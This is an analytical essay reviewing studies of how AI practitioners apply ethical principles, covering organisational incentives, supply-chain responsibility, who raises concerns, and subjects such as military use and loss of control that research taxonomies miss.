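Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told their university, NC State (2018), that they had been "unable to find any effect" and that the question was now what else the profession could do. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) goes further, citing the experiment and other studies to argue that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions and that the AI industry needs regulation. The industry may need regulation, but a study with a small sample can miss an effect that exists. The experiment also had no group that faced a legal penalty, so it can't show that regulation would have worked better.

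A test closer to real work would give developers a task with a hidden ethical problem, such as a data set in which a postcode reveals people's ethnicity. Half would receive a checklist, and the researchers would record who noticed the problem and what they did about it. This would measure conduct and identify developers who make an ethical decision without realising it. The researchers could not tell participants about the problem until afterwards, which is one reason such studies are harder to arrange than questionnaires.

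### One team, one scenario

Passi's team had between eight and eleven members and worked for an e-commerce company. Passi and Barocas chose the loan project because it showed the work of defining the problem especially clearly. They saw similar patterns in the company's other projects, so the loan project is less likely to have been a fluke, but those projects shared the same director and working habits. The fieldwork shows how an ethical choice can pass for a technical one, but not how often this happens.

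Scenarios have the same weakness, and the experiment happens to show how serious it is. The same 105 professionals responded to all the scenarios on the same occasion. McNamara and colleagues could have reported that about one in ten would break the rules if they had used only the scenario about copying data, or four in ten if they had used only the one about test-evading software.

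## Why principles fail to shape daily work

Many practitioners approve of ethical principles but don't apply them in their work. Some researchers suggest that practitioners may lack the necessary knowledge and tools, that their employers may reward other things, or that companies may divide the work so that everyone can leave the problem to someone else. Other researchers think it is a mistake to describe this as a gap between principles and practice, because people only work out what a principle means while they are building something.

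These explanations call for different remedies. If a team has no time to test for bias before launch, a training course will teach its engineers about bias but won't change the product they release.

### Missing knowledge and tools

Lack of expertise is one of the most common complaints in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Some practitioners know little even about their own employer's rules. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study in which Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners. The interviewees knew that their organisations had codes or guidelines but couldn't describe them. They were still sure that their organisations acted ethically.

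An engineer who knows the principles still has to turn them into a method. To test a hiring tool for fairness, someone has to choose which groups to compare, what to measure, how large a difference is acceptable, and what to do if the difference is larger. A software toolkit helps mainly with the measuring. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 41 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the tool passes if the threshold is 80% and fails if it is 85%.

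Engineers ask for numerical thresholds. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed an ethics specialist who had recommended fairness toolkits to engineers and was asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often neither the law nor the research provided an answer.

If missing knowledge is the main problem, training and better methods should change what teams do even if nothing else about their employer changes. Training is currently patchy. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, not all of whom worked on AI, in August 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 97 said ethical issues had definitely come up when they started their jobs, and 30 said they definitely had not. Olson and colleagues suggest a legal duty to train, modelled on US health privacy rules. They also cite research in which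 privacy champions in software teams rated code reviews and practical sessions above introductory training, so introductory training alone is probably not enough.

These studies contain little direct evidence that training changes behaviour. In the survey, women and Black respondents remembered more discussion of ethics when they started, and they were also more likely to feel that their employers valued their opinions on it. Training may be the reason. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the difference could equally come from the country or the employer. (The ACM experiment, in which a code of ethics had no measurable effect, tested a document rather than training.)

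The main problem with blaming ignorance is that experts also fail to change products. Of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed, 24 had graduate degrees and most had worked on responsible AI, yet they struggled to get their recommendations adopted. The researchers also cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure counts any auditor with at least one such recommendation, but the auditors' own ignorance can't explain why the recommendations weren't implemented.

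Defenders of training could reply that the product managers, unlike the specialists, did not understand the problem. That may well be true, but it is a reason to train managers, and most of the proposals are to train engineers.

### What employers reward

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, looked for obstacles within organisations. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations whose work involved responsible AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of them had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. In several organisations, leaders set up a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model about to go into use. To get attention, some participants asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

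The researchers grouped what participants told them under four questions that every organisation has to answer. They distinguished between common practices, newer practices and what participants hoped for.

| Question | Most common in 2019 | Beginning to appear | What participants hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do we act? | When the press or regulators apply pressure | Before problems occur | With a system for anticipating risks |
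| How do we measure success? | By poorly informed trade-offs with performance | With measures for the whole organisation | By results that include effects on society |
| Which structures do we rely on? | None that make anyone accountable | Support added to existing structures | Responsible AI in all product work |
| How do we resolve tensions? | By individual judgement, with incentives that conflict with the stated mission | With rigid incentives that discourage people from addressing the tensions | In line with the organisation's values |

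The last row shows that newer practice isn't always better. Participants described organisations that had learned to identify ethical tensions but had fixed targets that gave nobody a reason to deal with those tensions.

These interviews took place before the growth in dedicated roles that Deng and colleagues report. The later study by Ali and colleagues suggests why a job title may not be enough. They call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because these employees had to persuade colleagues they had no authority to instruct. Most product teams were friendly, but the specialists repeatedly met the same three obstacles.

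Launch dates were one reason principles failed to shape daily work. Leaders set the dates with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often consulted ethics specialists only after training the model. By then, almost any serious recommendation meant a delay, so a manager could refuse it even if they had no objection to the recommendation itself.

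Another obstacle was that companies steered their teams by a few figures, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern whom the researchers call James, whose company depended on keeping people engaged, had to look for proof that slowing the platform down would cost less money than the harm it prevented. James never saw evidence that strong. The company didn't require similar proof that the platform was harmless, so it carried on as before whenever the evidence was uncertain.

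The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation. James had three bosses in three months. A specialist who depends on goodwill has to rebuild it each time a team changes, while for someone with formal authority the change might only be a nuisance.

Some of the specialists adapted by changing how they spoke. One, Kate, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This presumably works much better when a fairer product is also a better one by the company's own measures.

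Ali and colleagues explain all this with decoupling, a theory from sociology in which an organisation adopts a formal policy to satisfy outsiders while its daily work goes on separately. Staff may ignore the policy, or they may carry it out even though it does little to achieve its goal, as when a company reviews every product for fairness but gives the reviewers no power to change anything. Researchers who surveyed companies on whether they carry out fairness reviews would count this company as a success.

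If rewards and authority are the obstacle, companies should give someone the power to stop a product. Several groups at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues recommended a veto that no other consideration could override, held at many levels, from individual employees to the board. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed already worked under compulsory assessments at the start of development, with a committee to approve sensitive uses. Most of them liked the arrangement. Participants also agreed that regulation with fines would get leaders' attention, although some feared crude rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. Neither study tested whether a veto or a compulsory review changes what companies release.

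Ryan and colleagues studied what happens when practitioners' own values conflict with their employer's. The background was the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google maintains that Gebru resigned.) Drawing on the literature and three workshops with 19 practitioners, the researchers stress imbalances of power, mistrust and lack of transparency. They recommend ombudsmen, review committees, an outside watchdog and trustworthy organisations for whistle-blowers, but also better training, so they evidently don't see knowledge and power as rival explanations.

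Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, do treat them as rivals. They interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. In every participant they found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that the engineers worried about harm but could not affect the outcome. One said of colleagues' concerns, "I think none of them get raised."

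The researchers name five mechanisms that keep principles from shaping daily work. Engineers work at a distance from users, which fragments responsibility. Companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes. Leaders reward speed over rigour. Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation. Companies also ask engineers to make ethical judgements they have no training to make.

From this they conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem, but the last of their five mechanisms is a lack of training. They propose putting people from other disciplines on the teams, which would address that lack. This may be better than trying to turn engineers into ethicists, but it is still a way of supplying missing knowledge. The interviews also probably can't show that training doesn't help. If every participant was aware of ethics and none had the power to act, the study had no comparison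 group. To separate the effect of skill from that of incentives, researchers would need to compare engineers with similar training under different incentives, or engineers with different training under similar incentives.

The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from people with a stake in it. Ali and colleagues told their participants that the study was about organisational barriers. Someone who has spent two years failing to change a product is also more likely to blame the launch schedule than their own advice. They may be right, but there are few interviews with the managers who turned the advice down. One exception was a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team. The director said fairness issues rarely came up because the company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias.

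A survey of ordinary software staff by Olson and colleagues provides a partial check on this explanation. Asked what counted most when their employer developed new features, 103 of 180 respondents chose high standards of quality, 30 chose satisfied users, 25 chose investors' expectations and 22 chose deadlines. Quality was an attractive answer because the question defined it to include safety and accessibility. Even so, these results don't support the idea that deadlines come first everywhere. Of the 22 respondents who chose deadlines, 14 said this priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who chose investors' expectations. The explanation therefore seems right about some workplaces, which may also be the ones that ethics specialists remember best.

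### Someone else's part of the system

A finished AI product usually contains parts from several companies. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about working on such products. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control, and may ignore harm that arises elsewhere.

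Some harms come from a combination of components rather than any single one. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second adapts it to score job applications, and employers buy the adapted model and decide how many applicants to interview. Suppose also that the scores of two equally large groups of applicants follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

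| Employer interviews | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top half of applicants | 56% | 44% | 79% |
| The top tenth | 12.6% | 7.4% | 59% |

The scores are the same in both rows, but the second employer's cutoff makes the difference between the groups much larger. The company that built the scoring tool may never learn where employers set their cutoffs, and employers may assume the company has already dealt with bias, yet each could honestly describe its own part as tested.

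*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses an AI system may not know about such a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when the parts are combined. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that companies along the chain rarely keep good enough records to trace a failure, and calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

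Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study of anti-trafficking systems shows how reasonable this can sound to the people involved. One investigator described several layers of validation and then said that the rest was "up to the courts to decide". Courts decide such cases on the evidence that reaches them, and by then the developers have already chosen which data to link and which patterns to treat as suspicious.

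If divided work is the problem, a veto inside one company won't solve it, because the harm may depend on a setting that another company chooses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators hold the company that uses the system mainly responsible, but also assign duties to suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the hiring example, the tool's maker might have to tell employers how the difference between groups grows as the cutoff rises, and the employer might have to check its own results.

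One reason for doubt is that people pass on responsibility even when the chain is short. Vakkuri and colleagues found developers who left it with the user, who is only one step away. Another reason is that most developers can see where their code fits. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, about 76% said it was always or mostly clear how their code would fit into the overall product, although only about a third said it was always clear how it would affect end users.

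Dividing the work may therefore give people an excuse more than a reason. An experiment could help distinguish the two by showing some engineers how their component later affects people. If the engineers then changed the component, they had lacked information, but if they still left the matter to others, better documentation along the chain would probably not help much.

### Principles that take shape in the work

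Do-Ngoc and Carmel dispute an assumption behind the explanations so far, that a principle exists first and practitioners then apply it or fail to. Like Ruster and Davis in *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025), they argue that people clarify and revise principles as they deal with particular data, users and problems.

The researchers chose the fight against human trafficking partly because many people in it already care strongly about an ethical purpose. In studies of technology companies, researchers can always blame bad practice on profit or lack of interest. Those explanations are less convincing for a survivors' organisation or a university team, yet practitioners in this field still disagreed about what responsible work required.

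The best example comes from participant B, whose team built a screening tool for workers who may be victims of exploitation. Front-line staff wanted the tool to include photographs, which would have helped it distinguish workers with similar names. The team weighed this benefit against the harm that collecting photographs might do to workers, and left the photographs out. A principle such as "respect privacy" could not have settled the question beforehand, because the tool needed some personal information to work at all, and the team learned what privacy meant for this tool only by making the decision.

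Do-Ngoc and Carmel divide the path from a concern to a finished system into four moments. A practitioner has to perceive an issue, judge it important, be able to act on it, and get the result built into the system and kept there. The concern can be lost at any of these points, and the remedy differs for each.

| Moment | How a concern disappears | Example from the interviews | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
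| Perception | Nobody recognises it | An investigator had little to say about racial profiling | Involve other professions and affected people in defining the problem |
| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | Harm to workers counted for less than revenue in supply-chain software | Record who made the trade-off and why |
| Action | People lack the means, or leave it to others | A developer wanted to work alongside future users but had no money, contacts or mandate for it | Provide resources and authority, and clarify responsibilities |
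| Building and keeping | The system includes only part of it, or falls out of use | Projects stopped maintaining tools after staff left | Track what happened to each concern and pay for upkeep |

This is more precise than "the gap between principles and practice" and helps explain why the same remedy can work in one place and fail in another. Ethics training might help the investigator but would not help the developer, who knew what to do but lacked the resources to do it.

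The account also shows that some decisions leave no trace. Someone who inspects B's tool will find no photographs, but can't tell whether the team rejected them or never thought of them. A visible safeguard may cover only part of a concern. One participant's approach to responsible AI was to "label it, audit it, validate it", which checks whether results are reliable but not whether anyone should have collected the data.

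The gap may still exist. Concerns can disappear only if they were there to begin with, so a table of the points where they disappear could equally describe four smaller gaps. Do-Ngoc and Carmel are more cautious in their conclusions than in their introduction, and conclude that the gap is "more complex than a linear problem of implementation".

If privacy means whatever practitioners work out for themselves, it is also hard in principle to say what was wrong with the approach of the participant who cared only about protecting data already held. Do-Ngoc and Carmel call this view narrow, and most people would agree, but that judgment requires a wider idea of privacy that doesn't depend on this participant's practice. That idea could come from the law or from the people whose data it was. A defender of the practice-based definition might answer that these standards also developed through practice,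 over a longer time and among more people. That seems right, but today's developers would still have a standard that existed before their project and that they can fail to meet.

Organisations are also part of the explanation. Participants could act on their concerns when they had time and resources, when they knew more than one professional field, and when they had a mandate that would outlast the project. An employer or funder provides the time, resources and mandate. B credited the team's careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Another participant could refuse to share victims' data with the police because protection was the unit's official task. The study relied on interviews, so it can't show whether concerns disappeared at the points where participants said they did.

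### Who speaks up, and whether it helps

Most of the remedies depend on someone raising a concern. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, which has the most detailed figures, 68 of the 181 people who answered the question (38%) said that their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. The survey didn't ask whether they did the work.

The researchers put further questions to the 123 respondents who had noticed ethical issues in their employer's software. The number who answered varies slightly.

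| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does your employer value your opinions on ethical issues? | 75 of 123 felt that it did |
| Could you intervene? | 30 of 121 rarely or never could |
| Did you tell more senior colleagues what you thought? | 23 of 122 rarely or never did |
| Did this influence the product? | 31 of 116 said rarely or never |

Most of these people spoke up at least some of the time, and most thought that it sometimes made a difference. A quarter of everyone who had noticed issues could rarely or never intervene. People from marginalised groups were more likely than others to say that they could act, which conflicts with much of the interview evidence. This result may reflect the unusual mix of countries in the sample, or people who expect their employer to listen may be more willing to report problems in a survey.

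Studies of people who are more deeply involved are more discouraging. Olson and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Widder and colleagues surveyed people who already spoke up about ethics at work. Their concerns included military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising. Progress often depended on their personal initiative, and fears for their careers or finances limited what they could risk. Arguing is riskier, for example, for an engineer who lacks savings or a secure visa.

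The specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described similar risks. Dave, who had started the ethics work at one company, left after realising that raising a problem near a launch would mean acting as a whistle-blower with "no protections in place". Several participants said that people from marginalised groups felt more obliged to speak up and ran greater risks when they did. Fear also affected the study. The researchers approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and four participants refused to be recorded.

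In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a much more dramatic figure. In a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had at least once kept quiet about safety, capability or accuracy in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who raised twenty safety problems and once let an exaggerated sales figure pass would belong to the 82%. The figure therefore doesn't support the headline's implication that most AI workers usually stay silent about safety. It also shouldn't count as evidence about the industry without the number of respondents and an account of how the agency found them.

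The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a person can tell senior colleagues about most concerns and still have kept quiet in one meeting. A better survey question would be whether respondents raised their most recent concern, with whom, and what happened next.

### What a list of challenges can and cannot show

Taxonomies such as the one by Pant and colleagues collect obstacles under a heading like "challenge". This suits some explanations better than others.

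| Explanation | How it appears in a list of challenges | What the list tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and tools | "Lack of training", "abstract guidelines" | Whether anyone could use the knowledge if they had it |
| What employers reward | "Short deadlines", "no budget", "resistance from managers" | That a single decision may lie behind several items |
| Divided responsibility | Seldom, or as "unclear roles" | Harm that depends on how several companies' parts combine |
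| Principles that take shape in practice | "Vague concepts", "conflicting values" | Concerns that nobody perceived and features that a team chose not to build |

Divided responsibility is hard to find by asking practitioners what makes ethics difficult, because it usually isn't a challenge for the person who benefits from it. A developer who believes that ethics is the customer's responsibility is unlikely to report it as a difficulty. If anyone mentions the problem, it will be the customer, but most studies of practitioners don't interview customers. Concerns that nobody noticed are even harder to find.

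A list also treats causes and effects as separate items of the same kind. In the study by Ali and colleagues, leaders set a launch date, teams consulted the ethics specialists late, and managers resisted the advice because following it by then meant delay. The specialists then relied on personal relationships, which the next reorganisation broke up. An analyst could code this as five challenges: time pressure, late involvement, resistance from managers, lack of authority and frequent reorganisation. If managers' resistance came up most often, the company might train its specialists in persuasion. But one specialist in the study thought early involvement would remove most of the teams' anger, which suggests that a compulsory review at the start would reduce several of the five challenges at once.

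More elaborate lists can have the same weakness. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the reasons nobody answers for AI systems into nine categories with 20 themes, and treats each category as a distinct condition. One theme covers gaps between organisations in a supply chain, and another covers systems that outsiders can't understand. But a supplier that keeps its model secret could cause both, and a regulator who treated them as separate problems might look for two solutions.

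Checklists are also hard to classify. Vlasceanu and colleagues count tools and checkboxes among the five mechanisms that keep concerns from affecting the product, because companies use them in place of thought. In the taxonomy by Pant and colleagues, a company's ethics checklist would normally go under "approach". Some of the specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said that a checklist wouldn't fix anything by itself but could bring in an expert, who would then start a proper conversation. Whether a checklist belongs under "approach" or "challenge" depends on what happens after someone ticks the box, which the code "uses a checklist" doesn't record.

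For each item on their lists, analysts could also record what the participant thinks caused the obstacle and who they think has the power to remove it. The participant may be wrong about both, but analysts could at least see when people on different teams attribute twenty complaints to the same launch date.

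## People and subjects left out

A concern gets into a taxonomy only if researchers reach someone who has it and ask a question that brings it out. So far they have mostly reached people in the United States and Europe and mostly asked about a few principles. Other participants and questions would have produced some different categories.

### Who took part

Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 130 included people in the United States, 62 in the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and nine in Asia. The review gives no count for Africa or Latin America. These figures count studies rather than people, so a study that recruited in several regions counts once in each, no matter how many participants came from there.

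The 130 studies that recruited in the United States are about 80% of the total, but a later section of the review gives that share as 38.42%, and the share that recruited in the United Kingdom as 14.21%. Deng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figures probably describe the researchers instead of the participants. Authors based in the United States contributed to 73 of the studies and authors based in the United Kingdom to about 27, which are 38.42% and 14.21% of 190. The total would come to 190 if a study with authors in two countries counted once for each. If so, 80% is the right figure for participants, and the evidence is more American than the later section suggests.

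Only 43% of the studies reported their participants' gender and race, and many of those noted that white, Western and male practitioners were overrepresented. Readers can't check the other studies for the same imbalance. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, women and Black respondents rated responsible AI values as more important than other groups did, so a study that included few of either may understate how much people care about these values.

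The range of jobs is narrow too. Most participants were machine learning engineers, specialists in responsible AI or user-experience researchers. Deng and colleagues want more studies of lawyers, compliance staff, executives and procurement officers. A procurement officer can decide that a company shouldn't buy a system, which few engineers can do.

The usual ways of finding studies tend to preserve this imbalance. According to *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022), Chinese and American AI researchers form separate citation networks even when they publish at the same conference, and few researchers from China take part in conferences on fairness. If research on practitioners follows the same pattern, a reviewer who starts from American papers and follows the citations will seldom find a Chinese one. Both large reviews relied partly on following citations, and Pant and colleagues also accepted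 only studies in English. Khan and colleagues, unusually, offered their questionnaire in Chinese because they expected language to be a barrier.

### Other countries, other concerns

A 2023 study by Di, which Deng and colleagues summarise, compared practitioners in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw big data and AI as a way to reduce regional income differences.

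Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI. That is partly justified, since broad acceptance of government surveillance, including facial recognition, seemed to go with little concern about privacy. But wanting to narrow the gap between rich and poor regions is also an ethical position about fairness. An analyst who had started with the Chinese interviews might have created a category for who should benefit from AI and found that the Americans said little about it.

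The review claims more broadly that many technically trained practitioners in Asia are enthusiastic about progress and play down responsible AI, often because their employers put innovation first. It cites six studies for this, which is very little evidence about a continent with more than half the world's people. One of the most common complaints in the American studies is also that employers put speed before ethics.

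European studies suggest that national practices can also add categories. Practitioners in Norway stressed giving users a voice in design, which fits that country's tradition of participatory design. Practitioners in Germany said that works councils, which represent employees within a company, had helped establish ethical frameworks. Pant and colleagues left most of the cells for users empty, and interviews in Norway might well have filled some of them.

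A taxonomy of principles could miss such differences. *One Venue, Two Conferences* cites observers who found many similarities between the ethics statements of Chinese and American institutions, yet researchers in the two countries disagree about practice. North American researchers now avoid some data sets that contain biometric information, while researchers in China have continued to publish them. The American critics never discussed their objections with the Chinese researchers who published such data sets, so nobody knows whether those researchers would have agreed.

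Some categories seem to work in both China and the United States. Di and Nishikawa (2025), in *Navigating ethical boundaries*, interviewed 98 tech workers in the two countries about conflicts between their own values and their companies' practices. They found three strategies: going along with the market, compromising one's own ethics, and upholding ethical guidelines while criticising them. Workers in the two countries carried out these strategies differently. Categories for how people respond to a conflict may therefore transfer better than categories for what worries them, although this comparison rests on two studies that share an author and cover the same two countries.

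There is even less evidence from Africa, Latin America and South Asia. Baldwin and colleagues' 2024 survey reached 43 countries, but they asked how familiar people were with principles the researchers had already chosen, a question that can't produce new categories. Deng and colleagues mention the Global South only once, when describing the working conditions of data annotators.

### Annotators and users

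Annotators label the examples an AI system learns from, so they may be the first to notice a biased instruction. Because Deng and colleagues reviewed only studies that included industry practitioners, much of what they report about annotators comes from the people who hire them.

Practitioners told researchers that annotators often lack the training to spot fairness or safety problems. The same studies found that annotators who do spot a problem have few ways to report it. Many work to tight deadlines for an outside vendor or platform and have little direct contact with the AI team. A company that heard only the practitioners' account would pay for training, which would not help annotators report the problems they already see. A taxonomy based on interviews with engineers is likely to list these problems as poor data quality. Annotators might instead have produced categories for pay, deadlines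 and access to the people who write the instructions.

Some teams have begun to revise pay, offer mental health support and talk to annotators more. Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) point out in *Global data empires* that studies of annotation have looked almost exclusively at work for American and European companies, even though China has a largely separate annotation industry.

Users' concerns are easier to collect, because millions of people write reviews in app stores. Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán (2024), in *The Best Ends by the Best Means*, gathered almost 5.9 million reviews of ten apps, including Instagram, TikTok and Uber. They started with seven concerns adapted from a 2011 framework for information technology and added a new one whenever both coders agreed that a review didn't fit. This produced nine more:

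- addictive design
- censorship
- content theft
- cyberbullying
- harmful advertising
- identity theft
- inappropriate content
- misinformation
- scams

Hardly any of these are categories in the practitioners' taxonomies. Several involve one person using an app to harm another. This fits the incident records, where fraud and manipulation are common, although developers seldom mention them. Users also give familiar words different meanings. In this taxonomy, accountability means being able to find someone at the company who will fix a problem, and discrimination includes getting fewer features because of where one lives.

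The reviews also leave out some people and subjects. A reviewer sees the finished product and can't know who labelled its data, and people harmed by an app they don't use have little reason to review it. Many of the complaints are about software in general, not AI. The categories also partly reflect the judgement of the researchers, who counted comments like "Love this app so much that I'm using it 24/7" under addiction, though the user was evidently happy.

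The numbers are a poor measure of how common each concern is. Only one of the first 50 reviews the team read raised any ethical concern, so the researchers filtered the rest by keyword and later ran extra searches for the rarer concerns. They had also removed several of the framework's values beforehand because they seemed too abstract for app reviews, so concerns about those values could not appear in the results. One of the removed values was the replacement of human contact by technology, which would be a serious omission in a study of companion chatbots.

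Researchers can lose these extra categories again when they combine studies. *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2026) surveys 37 studies using seven concerns fixed in advance: privacy, security, accessibility, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety. Ten of the sixteen concerns in the earlier taxonomy have no category of their own on this list. A coder could put addiction under safety and identity theft under security, but a developer who read the result might not learn that users complain about either.

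### Six subjects and where they fit

The table shows whether six subjects appear in two taxonomies of practitioners' views and in the Australian principles that many researchers use for coding. A subject has a place if a category or named concept covers it. It is marginal if it comes up only in a quotation or as a small part of something else.

| Subject | Pant and colleagues | Australia's eight principles | Deng and colleagues |
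|---|---|---|---|
| Users' needs | Marginal: practitioners' opinions of users | Place: accessibility, explanation and the right to challenge a result | Place: consulting end users |
| Environmental cost | None | Place: part of wellbeing | None |
| Labour conditions | Marginal: job loss, in one quotation | None by name | Marginal: annotators' pay and conditions |
| Military use | Marginal: cyber weapons, in one quotation | None | None |
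| Whether to build a system at all | Marginal: one remark about whether a client's project is "appropriate" | None | None |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Marginal: unpredictable behaviour | Marginal: human oversight, under accountability | None |

Only users' needs has a clear place in more than one column.

Practitioners give a very different picture when asked an open question. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, without defining ethics or listing principles. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022. Military use came up most often, in 17 responses, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Four respondents mentioned the environment, three mentioned people losing their jobs, and one mentioned underpaid data labellers.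 Only three mentioned worsening inequality, although a large share of the research on practitioners is about fairness.

Widder and colleagues warn that these counts don't show how common each concern is. The respondents chose to take part, some through online channels about software ethics, and many didn't work on AI. Like most such groups, this one was mainly Western, with 68 people in North America, 34 in Europe, four in Asia, three in South America and two in Africa. The survey does show that a subject nearly absent from the main taxonomies can rank first when researchers ask an open-ended question.

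Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by how much of an organisation's work they called into question. Some respondents wanted to fix a bug, while others objected to a feature, a whole product or the company's reason for existing. One contractor had to build a model to find people likely to take on more debt than they could afford. Making that model fair would only mean finding such people equally well in every group. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and felt that raising a concern was pointless because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

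Neither person fits easily into a taxonomy of needs, challenges and approaches. Those categories assume that a team is going to build the system and needs help to do it well. An engineer who thinks nobody should build it doesn't need a toolkit, and might not see a lack of time or money as an obstacle.

### Warnings from Anthropic

The clearest recent example of a missing subject, the risk of human extinction from AI, comes from outside research interviews. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Coxon wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

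*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably for keeping such systems safe.

Both men are practitioners by any definition in these studies, and an analyst could classify their remarks. In the taxonomy by Pant and colleagues, Coxon's remark about racing could go under organisational challenges, with a complaint from a practitioner whose managers wanted faster releases and who said that "the gas pedal is to the metal". Hubinger's remark that there is no plan could go under the need for tools and methods, with requests for help putting principles into practice. Both choices would be defensible, but readers of the resulting list would not learn that one man feared for everyone's lives and the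 other agreed.

Two statements can't show how many of their colleagues share this view. A public resignation letter is also meant to persuade, and people who are content with their employer don't write one. Hubinger's reply is harder to discount because he still worked for the company and had good reason not to embarrass it. But someone whose job is to prevent this danger is more likely than most people to think it serious.

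In studies published before 2026, researchers had little chance of hearing such views. Deng and colleagues found few studies of generative AI, and they say more research is needed at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who builds a loan-scoring model has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence in an interview about that model. In the taxonomy by Pant and colleagues, the participant who came closest to such a view said that AI was going to kill people, but "not in the way that everyone thinks", and then predicted rapid job losses.

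Machine learning researchers did rate a related danger as important when a survey asked about it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), preventing critical failures of AI systems was among the five issues they rated highest, along with preventing mass surveillance. This is weaker evidence of concern about losing control of advanced AI than it may seem, because a critical failure can happen without such a loss of control, and respondents gave almost every issue an average of about 2.5 out of 3.

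The exception was the risk from competition between the United States and China, which the researchers rated at 1.8 and the American public at 2.5. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each issue carefully, and they may have thought the competition dangerous but doubted that either could manage it. A low score for a race of this kind, or for one between companies like the race Coxon complained about, may therefore partly reflect doubt that it can be managed.

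### Why a subject is missing

A subject can be missing from a taxonomy because the researchers didn't ask a question that would bring it up, because they didn't ask the people who would have raised it, or because the participants had the chance to mention it and didn't. The gap looks the same in all three cases, but only the third is evidence of the participants' views.

Military use and the decision whether to build a system at all are mostly missing because of the questions interviewers ask. They typically ask how a team makes its product fair or transparent, which assumes the product should be built. At CSIRO, interviewers added one question about what the Australian principles left out, and it led interviewees to discuss where AI should not be used. The choice of interviewees may also contribute, since a study of large consumer technology companies will include few engineers who work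 on drones.

Labour conditions are missing largely because of who took part in the studies. Engineers rarely label data for a living, and only one of the 115 respondents to the open question mentioned labellers' pay. Loss of control is missing largely because few of the studies covered the companies that build the most advanced models. Surveying more engineers at banks and retailers wouldn't fill either gap.

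Environmental cost is the best example of a subject that people could have raised but mostly didn't. Four of the 115 engineers mentioned it. Tjikhoeri and colleagues had a category for sustainability from the start and ran a separate search for it, yet found fewer than 50 relevant reviews for their final set of 3,101. But when Khan and colleagues included sustainability in a survey list of 21 principles, it came second among practitioners. They may have understood the word more broadly than environmental cost. It seems that many people agree with sustainability when they see it on a list but seldom think of it unprompted.

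A subject's absence from a small study is weak evidence that practitioners don't raise it. If 4 in 115 practitioners would mention the environment unprompted, there is a 48% chance that none of 21 randomly chosen interviewees would mention it. Showing that practitioners don't raise a subject therefore takes a larger sample than showing that some do.

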